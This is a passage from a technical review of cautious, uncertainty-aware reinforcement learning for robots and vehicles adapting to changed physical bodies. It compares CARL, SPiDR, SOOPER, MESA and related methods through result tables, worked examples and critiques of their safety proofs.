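The penalty raises an action's cost when the simulators' predictions differ. In the earlier limb example, under a torque of 4 newton-metres, the 1 kg limb accelerates upward at 18.6 radians per second squared, while the 2 kg limb accelerates downward at 5.4, so the penalty is positive. With the motor off, both limbs accelerate downward at 29.4, because the mass cancels out. The penalty is then zero, even if the limb is about to hit something. The formula still needs the ordinary cost because the simulators can agree on an unsafe outcome. The penalty also fails to detect changes of shape that leave the motion the same, such as a wider car that steers like a narrow one.

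In simulation, SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks, whereas ordinary domain randomisation did not. An ensemble of eight simulators was enough in tests on three of the tasks. The safety proof assumes that the mismatch between the real machine and the simulators is bounded and that $\lambda$ is large enough. SPiDR's policy learns in training to avoid situations in which bodies behave differently from one another, and it does not adapt after deployment.

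SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, does keep learning on the target body. It starts with a cautious backup policy and an ensemble, and it estimates the backup's future cost with the ensemble's disagreement added at every step. A second policy, which seeks more reward, proposes each action. The robot carries it out only if

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic future cost} < d,$$

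and otherwise the backup acts. Suppose the budget $d$ is 5, the cost so far is 2 and the predicted future cost is 1.5. An uncertainty penalty of 1 gives a total of 4.5, so the new policy continues. A penalty of 2 gives 5.5, and the backup takes over. As the model learns the new body, the penalty shrinks and the backup has to intervene less often.

The reward-seeking policy trains inside the learned model, where it receives a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. The bonus draws it towards situations from which the model can learn, while the rule above limits what it may try on the real body. CARL has no such bonus, and its cautious scores favour actions that avoid possible bad outcomes, so it learns about the new body only from what it happens to observe while doing the task.

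Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, starting from policies trained under different dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five. The limit applies to the average total cost over 128 runs, so individual runs can still exceed it. Wendl and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, provided that the real dynamics lie within the model's range of plausible dynamics and the backup is safe across that whole range. Both conditions are in doubt for a body outside the pretraining range.

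Some evidence also suggests that penalizing uncertainty does little to increase reward. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) already penalized uncertainty when recomputing its training targets, and adding a penalty when choosing actions did not improve results on four simulated humanoid tasks. Averaging over the ensemble did help, because a planner that searches thousands of action sequences tends to find those that a single network rates too highly. But these tests measured reward on a body that did not change, where caution has little benefit.

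These penalties all rely on the model being uncertain where its predictions are wrong. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that outside the training data, the predicted reward and predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics. Its method treats high reward and low uncertainty as separate goals, rather than fixing one penalty weight. This produces a set of policies that balance the two goals differently, but someone still has to choose which policy to run first on the changed robot or vehicle.

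## What happened when the approaches were tested side by side?

Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches on their four tasks in 2020. They tested both versions of CARL against MB + Finetune, which plans with the same kind of model but without caution, and against RARL and PPO-MAML. PPO-MAML applies MAML to a policy that learns through PPO, a common algorithm that needs no dynamics model. RARL and PPO-MAML needed more data than CARL to train well, so the approximate number of pretraining episodes differed greatly:

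| Method | CartPole | Driving | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARL and MB + Finetune | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| RARL, 2 times | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| RARL, 20 times | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| PPO-MAML, 1,500 times | 75,000 | None reported | 150,000 |

PPO-MAML did not train stably on the driving task or the Baoding balls, and RARL could not learn to rotate the balls. Zhang and colleagues left those results out, so only CartPole and Half-Cheetah have results for every method.

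### The results of 2020

The differences were largest on the bodies furthest from those in pretraining:

| Method | Pole of length 2.5 | Car of width 0.20 | Cheetah, front foot disabled | Balls of size 0.029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL (State) | Reward above 70 | Completes the turn | About 1,400, fewest falls | Highest reward, fewest drops |
| CARL (Reward) | Reward above 70 | Collides in nearly every episode | About 750 | Similar to MB + Finetune |
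| MB + Finetune | Lower reward | Collides in nearly every episode | Nearly 1,200 | Lower reward, more drops |
| RARL, 20 times | Lower reward | Collides in nearly every episode | Nearly 1,200, falls in every episode | Did not learn |
| RARL, 2 times | Lower reward | Collides in nearly every episode | Poor | Did not learn |
| PPO-MAML | Lower reward | Did not train stably | Poor | Did not train stably |

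On poles of familiar length, MB + Finetune earned a high reward with few failures, and CARL (State) did slightly worse. Caution helps little when the model already predicts the pole's motion well. MB + Finetune's reward dropped sharply on unfamiliar lengths. PPO-MAML let the pole fall in nearly every episode, even at lengths from its own training range.

At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode. At 2.5, both versions of CARL kept the pole up for longer from the first episode on, but it still fell. The extra time helps only if a person or a backup system can use it to step in.

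CARL (State) had its clearest win in the driving task. It again did slightly worse than MB + Finetune on cars of familiar width, but as the cars got wider, MB + Finetune collided more often and got less reward. At a width of 0.20, only CARL (State) got round the corner. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the rewards, because a car's total can be positive only if it reaches the goal. The score counts only the best episode of each run, so it shows that the car could complete the turn but not how reliably. The collision count is better evidence of reliability. CARL (State) collided much less often than the other methods, and its collision rate fell as it adapted.

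RARL with 20 times as much pretraining was competitive with both versions of CARL on CartPole and in the driving task, except on the bodies furthest from the training range. When extra simulated training is easy to run and the expected change is moderate, these results give little reason to prefer CARL to RARL.

On Half-Cheetah, CARL (State), MB + Finetune and the longer-trained RARL began with similar rewards. CARL (State) moved ahead about halfway through the ten episodes and finished about 17 per cent above MB + Finetune. RARL's rewards were about the same as MB + Finetune's, but under RARL the robot's head hit the floor in every episode. CARL (Reward) started far behind and improved a good deal, but its reward reached only 750.

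With the Baoding balls, CARL (State) earned more reward than MB + Finetune at five of the six sizes and dropped the balls less often at all six. CARL (Reward) earned the same reward as MB + Finetune at the familiar size and less at the others, and it dropped the balls more often.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CARL "consistently outperforms strong adaptation baselines". That is a fair description of CARL (State) on bodies well outside the pretraining range, but not of CARL (Reward), which lost to a planner with no caution on two of the four tasks.

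### How much of the difference was due to caution?

CARL (Reward) and MB + Finetune give the clearest comparison because they differ only in how they score plans in the target environment. Any consistent gap between them should therefore come from CARL (Reward)'s caution about low reward, but the effect varied by task. Caution helped with the longest poles, made no clear difference with the widest car, and hurt with the cheetah and the balls. The result for the balls is the least informative because PDDM's predictions vary little, which limits the effect of caution.

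CARL (State) did much better, but it also had labels for catastrophic states, which MB + Finetune lacked. MB + Finetune kept familiar cars on the road, so it must have learned something about the road's edge from the reward or from how the car moved. Still, part of CARL (State)'s advantage may come from these labels, and part from the enormous penalty it puts on catastrophic states.

Testing a planner with the same labels but an ordinary penalty, one that a large enough reward could outweigh, would distinguish between these explanations. If it did as well as CARL (State) on wide cars, the labels would explain the gain. If it crashed as often as MB + Finetune, the extreme weight on safety would be the likelier cause.

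Zhang and colleagues also compared individual episodes in which the cautious and standard planners used the same model weights. With a pole of length 1.0, CARL (State) moved the cart much further along the rail to keep the pole upright, at a higher risk of running off the end. With a car of width 0.15, CARL (State) drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the standard planner clipped the corner. In some runs, CARL (State) swung very wide, backed up and then finished the turn. When the cheetah's disabled foot was too far back, CARL (State) recovered by changing the angles of the other joints in the front leg. Retraining can't explain these differences, since the weights were identical. However, these individual episodes do not show how often each planner would succeed.

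The contribution of retraining is harder to judge. On the longest pole and the widest car, caution led to higher rewards from the first episode, before the model could have learned much about the new body. On the cheetah, it did so only later. Testing a cautious planner with a frozen model would show how much of the final result depends on adaptation. Without that test, some apparently safe adaptation could be safe behaviour by a controller that learns very little.

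### The contests with RARL and PPO-MAML

These comparisons isolate the effect of caution much less well, because CARL plans with a learned model, while RARL and PPO-MAML train a policy from reward. A planner with a good model might beat both without any caution. MB + Finetune, which plans without caution, equalled RARL's reward on the cheetah with a twentieth of the pretraining episodes.

The amount of pretraining also complicates the comparison. Giving RARL 20 times as many episodes as CARL is arguably fair, because failures in pretraining do no harm and an engineer would normally keep training until the policy stopped improving. RARL's reward on the cheetah was poor with twice CARL's data and nearly 1,200 with 20 times as much, but two points can't show whether it would have kept rising with more. CARL also does far more computation for each decision, so a count of episodes understates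 the resources it needs.

Zhang and colleagues say that they did not tune CARL's settings extensively either. They took most of the settings for CartPole and Half-Cheetah from PETS, the planner CARL builds on, and copied the adversary for those two tasks from the original RARL experiments. They had to design their own adversary for the driving task, so RARL's weakness on wide cars may be due more to that adversary than to adversarial training in general.

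PPO-MAML couldn't balance the poles it trained on, so trying it on unfamiliar ones wasn't really a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may need many more adaptation episodes than the ten it had. *CARoL* (2025), which presents a way to adapt robots using policies already trained for related settings, reports that MAML still performed poorly after extensive testing, but that with enough training it would eventually have matched a policy learned from scratch. MAML with a penalty for cost also failed in tests by Moeini and colleagues, although those tests changed the task and not the body.

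Three groups thus got poor results when they used MAML to adapt a policy. Each ran it as a comparison for its own method and had less reason to perfect it, but the repeated failures suggest that it is difficult to use. They do not show that meta-learning is a bad idea for changed bodies, because GrBAL, which applies the same idea to a dynamics model, had already adapted to newly disabled joints on the cheetah in 2018. Zhang and colleagues cite GrBAL as complementary to their work but did not include it in the comparison.

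GrBAL would have been the most useful addition. Four controllers would be enough to separate fast adaptation from caution:

| | Plans for average reward | Also penalises predicted catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains on old and new data | MB + Finetune | CARL (State) |
| Adapts to recent motion through meta-learning | GrBAL | GrBAL with CARL's penalty |

If the whole right-hand column had fewer catastrophes than the left, caution would be helping however the model adapts. If GrBAL with the penalty did best of all, the two ideas would complement each other, as Zhang and colleagues expected.

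The missing comparisons are simpler for the policies that do not plan. Two are a policy trained on varied bodies without an adversary and EPOpt, which trains a policy on the ones where it performs worst. A third is RARL with a penalty for catastrophic states in pretraining, which would give it the same safety information as CARL (State).

Finally, a policy that is given the new body's physical parameters would show how much better a controller could do if it did not have to infer them. Kwon and colleagues later included such controllers, which they call oracles. They also reduced unequal tuning by keeping an existing algorithm's settings unchanged when they added their method to it.

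### CARL against MESA

A year later, Luo and colleagues tested CARL against MESA, their own method with a meta-learned safety critic. Their version of CARL predicts unsafe states, so it corresponds to CARL (State). They also ran CARL-Offline, which learns from the same kind of recorded source data as MESA instead of collecting its own.

CARL and CARL-Offline did best on Navigation 1, the first of two tasks in which a controller steers past walls to a goal. They made little progress on Navigation 2 or with the disabled cheetah and ant, so their few violations with those two bodies are not evidence of skill. MESA learned to run with both bodies.

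This seems hard to reconcile with the 2020 result, in which CARL (State) did better than every other method on a cheetah with a disabled joint. The difference may come from the methods CARL was compared with. In 2020, the other methods had ten episodes to adapt, and none scored much above 1,200. MESA and most of the methods compared with it use soft actor-critic, which keeps improving a policy through long training on the target body. A reward of 1,400 could look like very little progress next to a policy trained for hundreds of episodes. If so, CARL would be better in the first few episodes, and a method that keeps training a policy would overtake it later.

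Luo and colleagues blame CARL's planning algorithm, and that explanation is also plausible. CARL looked only ten steps ahead on the cheetah in 2020, and it failed completely on the Baoding balls until Zhang and colleagues replaced its usual planner with a stronger one. The source of the training data is a less likely cause, because CARL and CARL-Offline had similar trouble. Luo and colleagues could have tested their explanation by giving CARL the stronger planner, or by using CARL's predictions of danger to veto a soft actor-critic policy's actions.

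MESA also had an advantage unrelated to planning, because it had recorded data from the target body, including violations. As Luo and colleagues describe it, CARL learns only from the source environments before it starts on the new body. Unless accident records already exist, a fair comparison would add the violations in MESA's dataset to its total or give CARL the same data.

### Later comparisons on one set of tasks

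Later studies have mostly compared newer methods with one another instead of repeating the 2020 comparison. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) is the closest successor. Its controller estimates a hidden description of the body from recent experience, acts cautiously while that estimate is poor, and becomes less cautious as more data arrive. Han and Feng compared it with a policy trained on one body, domain randomisation, SPiDR (which penalises disagreement between simulators), PEARL (a meta-learning method that infers a hidden description from experience instead of updating the policy's weights), and training against an adversary. The adversary distorts the controller's observations, unlike RARL's, which pushes on the body.

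All but PEARL used the same underlying learning algorithm, which removes one of the main confounds of 2020. In the first task, PointGoal2, a simulated robot must reach a goal without entering hazard zones or hitting objects, while its mass, damping and motor gearing vary. In the second, an automated car follows another vehicle through stop-and-go traffic. The limits on total cost were 10 and 20. These are the results on new bodies:

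| Method | PointGoal2: reward | PointGoal2: cost (limit 10) | Driving: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one body | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Adversary on observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| PEARL | 46.1 | 10.8 | – | – |
| Han and Feng, without caution | 54.2 | 10.1 | – | – |
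| Han and Feng, complete | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

In training, every method met the PointGoal2 limit to within the variation between runs, but only the complete controller met it on the new bodies. Domain randomisation exceeded the limit there by even more than the policy trained on one body. In the driving task, domain randomisation earned the highest average reward and went only slightly over the limit. However, the order of the methods by reward in that task is uncertain because the rewards varied so much, with a reported spread of about 160 points for the complete controller and about 175 for domain randomisation.

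The driving test clearly took the controller outside its training conditions, because practically every test car had weaker brakes than any car in training. Brake strength ranged from 50 to 100 per cent of the default in training and from 20 to 50 per cent in the tests. The test cars could also have less tyre grip and a mass further from normal. However, the cost at each moment is the speed at which the car is closing on its neighbours, divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres ahead has a cost of 0.2. The total can therefore show how often and how badly the car took risks, but not how many collisions followed.

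Han and Feng also measured the effect of caution separately. Their baseline without a body estimate was the policy trained on one body. Domain randomisation is a closer match because, like their controller, it trains on varied bodies. Compared with domain randomisation, estimating the body lowered the cost on PointGoal2 from 35.9 to 10.1, and adding caution lowered it to 8.9. By this comparison, about 95 per cent of the reduction came from estimating the body. Caution reduced the reward by about 9 per cent.

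Caution mattered early in adaptation, which these averages don't show. Without it, the cost began above the limit and fell as the controller gathered data, while the complete controller stayed below the limit throughout. The first moments matter most in safety-critical adaptation, so caution can prevent the most important failures even if it improves the average only slightly.

PEARL came close to the cost limit on unfamiliar bodies, so at least one form of meta-learning can transfer reasonably well, even though PPO-MAML failed. PEARL needs recent experience to infer the body, but unlike PPO-MAML, it does not have to improve a whole policy from a few episodes of reward.

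Wendl and colleagues controlled their comparison even more tightly. Their method, SOOPER, and its three competitors all used the same kind of learned model and started from the same policy. One competitor, SAILR, also hands control to a backup policy when it predicts danger. The others, CRPO and a primal-dual method, are standard ways to train a policy under a cost limit, with no guarantee about what happens during learning. Wendl and colleagues recorded the largest cost at any point in learning, so safe behaviour later on could not offset a dangerous start. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks. Because the methods shared a starting policy and a kind of model, the difference probably comes from how each one explores and when it falls back on safe behaviour. All four methods keep learning on the target body, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robust fixed policy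 would have been safer.

In each of these comparisons, the team that proposed the winning method also ran the tests. This is normal in machine learning and does not make the results wrong, but small choices of task and tuning probably favour the new method. SPiDR, for example, stayed within the cost limit on all six of its designers' tasks but went slightly over on PointGoal2 in Han and Feng's tests. CARL's two results on disabled cheetahs may differ partly for the same reason.

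Different teams found that preparing a controller for an unfamiliar body slightly reduced its performance on a familiar one. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares its method with PolyGRAD, the model-based method from which it was developed. PolyGRAD did slightly better on the unchanged body and worse when the physical parameters changed. CARL (State) differed from MB + Finetune in the same way, although it uses cautious planning rather than robust training.

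At least one study has directly compared adaptation with training a fixed policy on varied bodies. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) disturbed the actuators of simulated robots and compared a controller that corrects itself online with two that had trained on the same random disturbances: a fixed policy and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. The varied training helped somewhat but did not remove the loss of performance, and the fixed policy did worst, with a median reward of 0.115 during the disturbance. This is good evidence for adaptation, since the fixed policy had trained for these disturbances. But the comparison measures reward and control error, and a controller that falls once can still recover well on both.

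## How cautious should the controller be, and when does caution fail?

An engineer has to set CARL's level of caution before using it on the new body. In CARL (Reward), the setting is the caution level $\gamma$. In CARL (State), the settings are the threshold $\beta$ above which a network's output counts against a step, and the weight $\lambda$ of the penalty applied each time one does. Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma=50$ and $\beta=0.5$ by rule of thumb and made $\lambda$ arbitrarily large. Of the three, they tested other values only for $\beta$.

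CARL (State) was tested on all four tasks with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The lowest threshold did not reliably give the fewest catastrophes, even though each network votes against a plan sooner when the threshold is lower. In the driving task, 0.75 led to the most collisions with wide cars, as expected, but 0.25 did much worse overall than either of the others. At 0.25, the car often did not make the turn at all, and sometimes it then hit other road edges that it had not encountered in training.

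The size of the penalty helps to explain this. A single vote carries a penalty of 10,000 and reaching the goal earns 100, so the planner rejects the turn if every path round the corner draws a vote. It must then choose another path, and the networks are unlikely to vote against an edge that no car touched in pretraining, because that edge has no catastrophe labels. Strong caution about dangers seen in pretraining probably pushed the car towards such an edge.

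On the cheetah, a threshold of 0.25 gave a higher reward in the first few episodes than the two higher thresholds, with about as many head collisions, so the robot stayed up longer before it fell. The two higher thresholds gave the best final rewards. On CartPole and the Baoding balls, the threshold made little difference, perhaps because the networks' estimates are mostly close to 0 or 1 and so produce the same vote at all three settings. On familiar poles and cars, a threshold of 0.75 did best.

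Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 0.5 is the best choice overall. They could compare thresholds in their target environment because a crash there does no damage. With a real car, the engineer would have to tune the threshold in simulation, for example by pretraining on the narrower cars and holding out the widest ones as a test. That would show which threshold suits a slightly wider car, but not necessarily one twice as wide.

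### A rerun with other settings

CARL-blog, the website of a TU Berlin course project from winter 2022/23, describes a rerun of the CartPole experiment. The project tried caution levels of 30, 50 and 70 for CARL (Reward), and half, one and two times the normal penalty for CARL (State). An episode lasted 200 steps, so a reward above 190 is close to the maximum.

| Pole length | CARL (Reward) | CARL (State) |
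|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Best rewards above 190; failed in the first one or two episodes | Best rewards above 190; at most one failure, none with the double penalty |
| 1.5 | Failed in every episode, except the last one at caution 70 | Failed in every episode; best reward about 123 |
| 2.0 | Failed in every episode; highest reward at caution 70 | Failed in every episode; highest reward with half the penalty |

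Each setting had one run, and all the runs started from the same pretrained model. If the caution level made no difference, the highest of the three levels would still do best at any given length one time in three. The penalty results look even more like chance. At length 1.5, both half and double the normal penalty did better than the normal one, which is hard to explain as an effect of caution.

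Changing the penalty weight might also make no difference, because the penalty far exceeds the reward at all three settings. If one particle in 20 triggers a vote at one step, the average penalty is 500 at the normal weight and 250 at half that weight, while a 25-step plan for the pole can earn only about 25. Nearly all plans should therefore rank in the same order at all three settings. The weight would have to fall to about a twentieth of its normal value before the reward could offset a single particle's vote.

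In a single run at length 1.5 and caution 70, CARL (Reward) kept the pole up for a whole episode with a reward above 190. Unless the project's small changes to the code made the task easier, this one success shows that the rail is long enough to balance a pole of that length, which the 2020 tests had left open. The failures at that length were therefore due to the controllers. It is still unclear whether the rail is long enough for a pole of length 2.0.

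### Where no setting is cautious enough

A car drives parallel to the road edge with its centre 0.07 away. Every car in pretraining was less than 0.10 wide, so at this distance it extended less than 0.05 towards the edge and cleared it by more than 0.02. A car 0.20 wide extends 0.10 and overlaps the edge by 0.03. Because the pretraining data contains only the narrower cars, every example at this position is labelled safe, and the catastrophe predictor has learned that the position is always safe.

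Suppose the predictor has fitted those data perfectly. The training widths are uniform between 0.05 and 0.10, so at a distance $x$ between 0.025 and 0.05 from the edge, the share of training cars that touch it is

$$P(x) = \frac{0.10 - 2x}{0.05}.$$

Closer than 0.025 they all touch, and beyond 0.05 none do. Setting $P(x)=\beta$ gives the distance at which the networks begin to vote against a position:

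| Threshold $\beta$ | Networks object when the centre is closer than | Widest car with enough room there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.0375 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.0875 |
| Just above 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Even the most cautious threshold leaves only enough room for the widest car in training, and the new car needs twice as much. Raising the penalty weight can't help, because the weight is multiplied by zero votes. Using only the worst particles doesn't help CARL (Reward) either, because all of them show the car safely on the road. Disagreement between the ensemble's predictions signals a lack of data, but there are plenty of data at this position, all from narrower cars, so more pretraining would make the five networks' predictions agree more closely on the wrong answer.

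CARL (State) nevertheless steered a car of this width round the corner, probably because its uncertain path predictions and gradually rising catastrophe estimates made it leave extra room. Both effects shrink as the model improves, which would make the wide car less safe if nothing replaced them. But the collision rate fell during adaptation, so the controller probably learned something useful about the new car.

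### Can the first crash correct the predictor?

This requires adaptation to retrain the catastrophe predictor, and accounts differ on whether it does. The published algorithm mentions retraining only for the dynamics model, and the TU Berlin project describes the predictor's weights as fixed after pretraining. In the experiments, however, the same networks predicted both the dynamics and catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues added a catastrophe indicator to the state and its prediction error to the training loss. In the released code, the planner likewise reads the probability of catastrophe from the last entry of each predicted state.

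Retraining these networks with the same loss would update both the dynamics and catastrophe predictions. Even if the adaptation code left out the catastrophe part of the loss, the catastrophe estimates would still shift, because they depend on weights that the dynamics prediction also uses. So the catastrophe predictor very probably changes during adaptation, though we can't infer from this how much it learns from one crash.

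The controller may learn slowly if old and new data are mixed without recording which car they came from. The wide car touches the edge as soon as its centre comes within 0.10 of it, and the episode ends. This crash adds a catastrophic label at a distance where every training car had at least 0.05 to spare. Suppose the pretraining data contain nine safe passes at that position and heading. After $n$ crashes there, the share of catastrophic labels is $n/(n+9)$. It takes 10 crashes to push this share above 0.5, and the driving test has only ten adaptation episodes. A threshold of 0.25 would need 4 crashes and one of 0.75 would need 28. These numbers are only rough, because real networks also generalise between nearby positions.

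For width in particular, measuring the car is a much better solution. With the measured width $w$, the controller can apply the rule that a position $x$ is catastrophic when $x \le w/2$, which holds for cars of any width. A network that only receives $w$ as an extra input might still extrapolate badly, since it would have to learn the rule from narrow cars.

### Gentle actions reveal little

Weak brakes are easier to detect than extra width because they affect the car's motion. In Han and Feng's driving task, the default car has a mass of 1,000 kg and a maximum brake force of 18,000 newtons. The worst car in training has 10 per cent more mass than the default and half the brake force. Ignoring air resistance, it slows at $9{,}000/1{,}100 \approx 8.2$ m/s² and stops from 20 m/s in about 24 metres. The worst test car has 20 per cent more mass than the default and a fifth of the brake force,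 so it slows at only 3 m/s² and needs 67 metres. If a cautious controller plans for the worst training car and starts braking 24 metres from an obstacle, the test car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

One hard stop on an empty road would reveal the fault, because the car would slow at 3 m/s² when the model predicts at least 8.2. If the driver presses the brake to only a tenth of its range, and deceleration is proportional to the command, the car slows at 0.3 m/s² when the model predicts at least 0.82. Measurement noise can easily hide a difference that small.

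To put this exactly, suppose the measured deceleration is $y_t = k u_t + \text{noise}$, where $u_t$ is the brake command, $k$ is the unknown brake strength and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares estimate of $k$ then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t u_t^2}.$$

A car that brakes and steers gently is safer for the moment, but it takes longer to learn what it can safely do. If the controller makes its commands a tenth as large, it needs a hundred times as many measurements to reach the same accuracy.

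Control theory calls this problem *dual control*, because each action both moves the system and provides information about it. In principle, the controller can plan for both purposes at once if it treats its own knowledge as part of the state. Let $b$ be the probabilities it assigns to the possible bodies. The best achievable future reward then satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + V(s',b')\big],$$

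where $b'$ is the updated set of probabilities after the controller sees the result of $a$. An action that earns nothing now can be the best choice if it improves $b'$ enough.

For example, a car might be equally likely to have strong or weak brakes. It gets a reward of 10 per corner if a test has shown that its brakes are strong. Otherwise it has to drive slowly and gets 5. A brake test reduces the total reward by 3. With one corner ahead, the expected reward is $7.5-3=4.5$ with the test and 5 without it. With ten corners ahead, it is $75-3=72$ with the test and 50 without it. A planner that considers only the next corner will therefore never run the test. Solving the equation exactly is impractical for most robots and vehicles, because the plan has to account for everything the controller might learn.

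The actions also have to vary. If the car has an unknown constant drag $c$ as well, its deceleration is $ku+c$. Suppose it always brakes at $u=0.1$ and slows at 0.5 m/s². Then $k=3$ with $c=0.2$ fits the data, and so does $k=5$ with $c=0$. These values predict 3.2 and 5 m/s² under full braking, and no amount of braking at 0.1 can show which is right. A second command of 0.3 can, because the two predictions are then 1.1 and 1.5. *Persistent excitation* is the condition that the inputs keep varying enough to separate all the unknown parameters. With $\phi_t = (u_t, 1)$, it requires that over every period of some fixed length,

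$$\sum_t \phi_t\phi_t^\top \succeq \alpha I$$

for some $\alpha>0$, meaning that the data contain at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of $k$ and $c$. Constant braking fails the condition however long it lasts.

CARL's score does not reward informative actions. Slow, wide turns give it data only about that kind of driving, so if the model remains uncertain about faster driving, the controller keeps the car slow and never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. The car that did not turn at a threshold of 0.25 is an extreme case, since it could learn nothing about turning. The bonus for uncertainty that Wendl and colleagues use in SOOPER is a simple way to make a controller seek information. Danger also depends on where the controller acts, so a hard stop on an empty road can be both informative and safe.

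### Reducing caution as knowledge grows

A fixed level of caution is probably too high once the controller knows the body well. In Han and Feng's method, a network predicts the whole distribution of an action's future cost instead of only the average, and the controller looks at the worst part of it:

$$Q_c^{\eta}(s,a,\hat z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U[\eta,1]}\big[Z_\tau(s,a,\hat z)\big].$$

Here $\hat z$ is the estimated description of the body, $Z_\tau$ is the $\tau$-th quantile of the predicted cost, and $\eta$ is the level of caution. Suppose ten equally likely costs are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 26. Their average is 9, which satisfies a limit of 10. With $\eta=0.5$ the controller averages only the five highest costs and gets 14, which exceeds the limit, so it has to look for a safer action.

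The controller makes a few small adjustments to the policy's proposed action to reduce the predicted cost while keeping the reward high and the action close to the original. It then moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the adjusted action. If the policy proposes a brake command of 0.2 and the adjusted command is 0.6, the car brakes at 0.3 when $\eta=0.25$. Reducing $\eta$ makes the controller less cautious in two ways. It lowers the predicted cost by including more of the milder outcomes in the average, and it makes the controller apply less of the correction.

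Han and Feng prove that without any extra caution the expected cost is at most $d + L_c\,\epsilon(N)$. The limit is $d$, $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in $\hat z$ after $N$ observed steps, and $L_c$ is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. The controller meets the limit if caution lowers the expected cost by enough to cover this excess:

$$\Delta_c(\eta,\hat z) \ge L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

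If $L_c=4$ and the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the required reduction is 4 after one step, 1 after 16 steps and 0.4 after 100. A further theorem guarantees that a sufficient $\eta$ always exists after some number of steps $N_{\min}$. It doesn't specify how large $N_{\min}$ is, and it guarantees nothing before then, when the controller has the least data. The proof also requires that caution strictly reduce the cost, but Han and Feng establish only that caution doesn't increase it.

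The safety result depends on four main assumptions:

- The real body lies within the distribution of bodies used in training.
- The expected cost changes smoothly with the description of the body.
- The trained policy meets the cost limit in simulation.
- The errors and cost reductions measured in simulation are reliable bounds on the real ones, with a stated probability.

The fourth assumption is weak in practice. Han and Feng set $\eta$ from simulated measurements of the estimation error, the cost's sensitivity to it, and the benefit of caution. Their theory requires pessimistic values of all three, but they used medians in the experiments. About half of the simulated bodies therefore had a larger estimation error than the schedule allowed for.

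Their tests also violate the first assumption. In PointGoal2, the robot's mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default in training but reached twice the default in the tests, even at the mildest of three levels of change. Almost all the test cars had weaker brakes than any car in training. The theorem doesn't cover these robots and cars, so only the experiments provide evidence that the method works on them.

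That evidence is fairly good for simulation. Han and Feng trained on 2,048 environments and tested on 64 new ones with ten random seeds each. In PointGoal2, the average cost stayed below the limit at all three levels of change. As data arrived, $\eta$ fell but levelled off near 0.25, because below that value caution no longer reduced the cost. SPiDR, whose caution is fixed in training, sometimes stopped the robot altogether. Han and Feng's adjustments took less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer, well within the 50 milliseconds available at a typical control rate.

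A more basic problem is that the schedule reduces caution as data accumulate, without checking whether the model predicts those data well. The method combines the evidence from $N$ steps by multiplying $N$ Gaussian distributions. If each has variance $v$, the product has variance $v/N$, even when their means are far apart. The estimate therefore looks more certain with every step, even when no description from training fits the robot or vehicle. For example, the method might settle on the weakest brakes in training with high confidence when the real brakes are much weaker.

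The schedule also assumes that the body and the road stay the same. If a car drives for an hour on dry tarmac and then reaches ice, $N$ is large and caution is low just when the estimate becomes wrong. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for such changes in future work. A controller could instead become more cautious whenever its measured costs exceed the limit. That works for small, recurring costs, but if the first unsafe event is a crash, the correction comes too late.

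### Learning when to be careful

In all these methods, a designer must define caution through catastrophe labels, a cost or a penalty. *Learning to Be Cautious* argues that building in safety information or cautious behaviour for each task invites mistakes, because nobody can foresee every situation. It presents tasks in which the cautious behaviour is progressively less obvious, and an algorithm meant to show that a system can learn when and how to be careful. The problem arises even in simple control tasks. Slowing down is usually cautious in a car, but CARL (State) moved the cart much further along the rail to keep a long pole from falling, and a rule that equated caution with small movements would have let it fall.

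A controller can also monitor whether its model still applies. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) demonstrates this approach in an autonomous driving setting. Its controller, SODA-MPC, plans with an ensemble while a monitor checks for unreliable predictions. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar situation, a fallback controller takes over and chooses actions by calculating which states are reachable. This addresses the main weakness of a schedule based on the amount of data, because a surprise can restore caution at any time. However, the monitor can only respond to a problem after it detects something unusual. Weak brakes would produce a clear signal at the first hard stop, but a wide car that steers like a narrow one would produce none before it touched the edge.

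## Can a safety filter guarantee anything while the controller adapts?

A monitor that waits for something unusual may react too late. A safety filter, or shield, checks every action before the robot or vehicle carries it out and substitutes another if it predicts an unsafe result. MESA's safety critic does this with a learned estimate of danger, without a proof of safety. Other filters have proven guarantees, which are useful during adaptation because a sound filter keeps the machine safe even if the policy is half-trained or wrong. But the filter relies on its own prediction of what the machine will do, and that prediction may be wrong once the machine's physical parameters have changed.

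### Barrier functions and stopping distance

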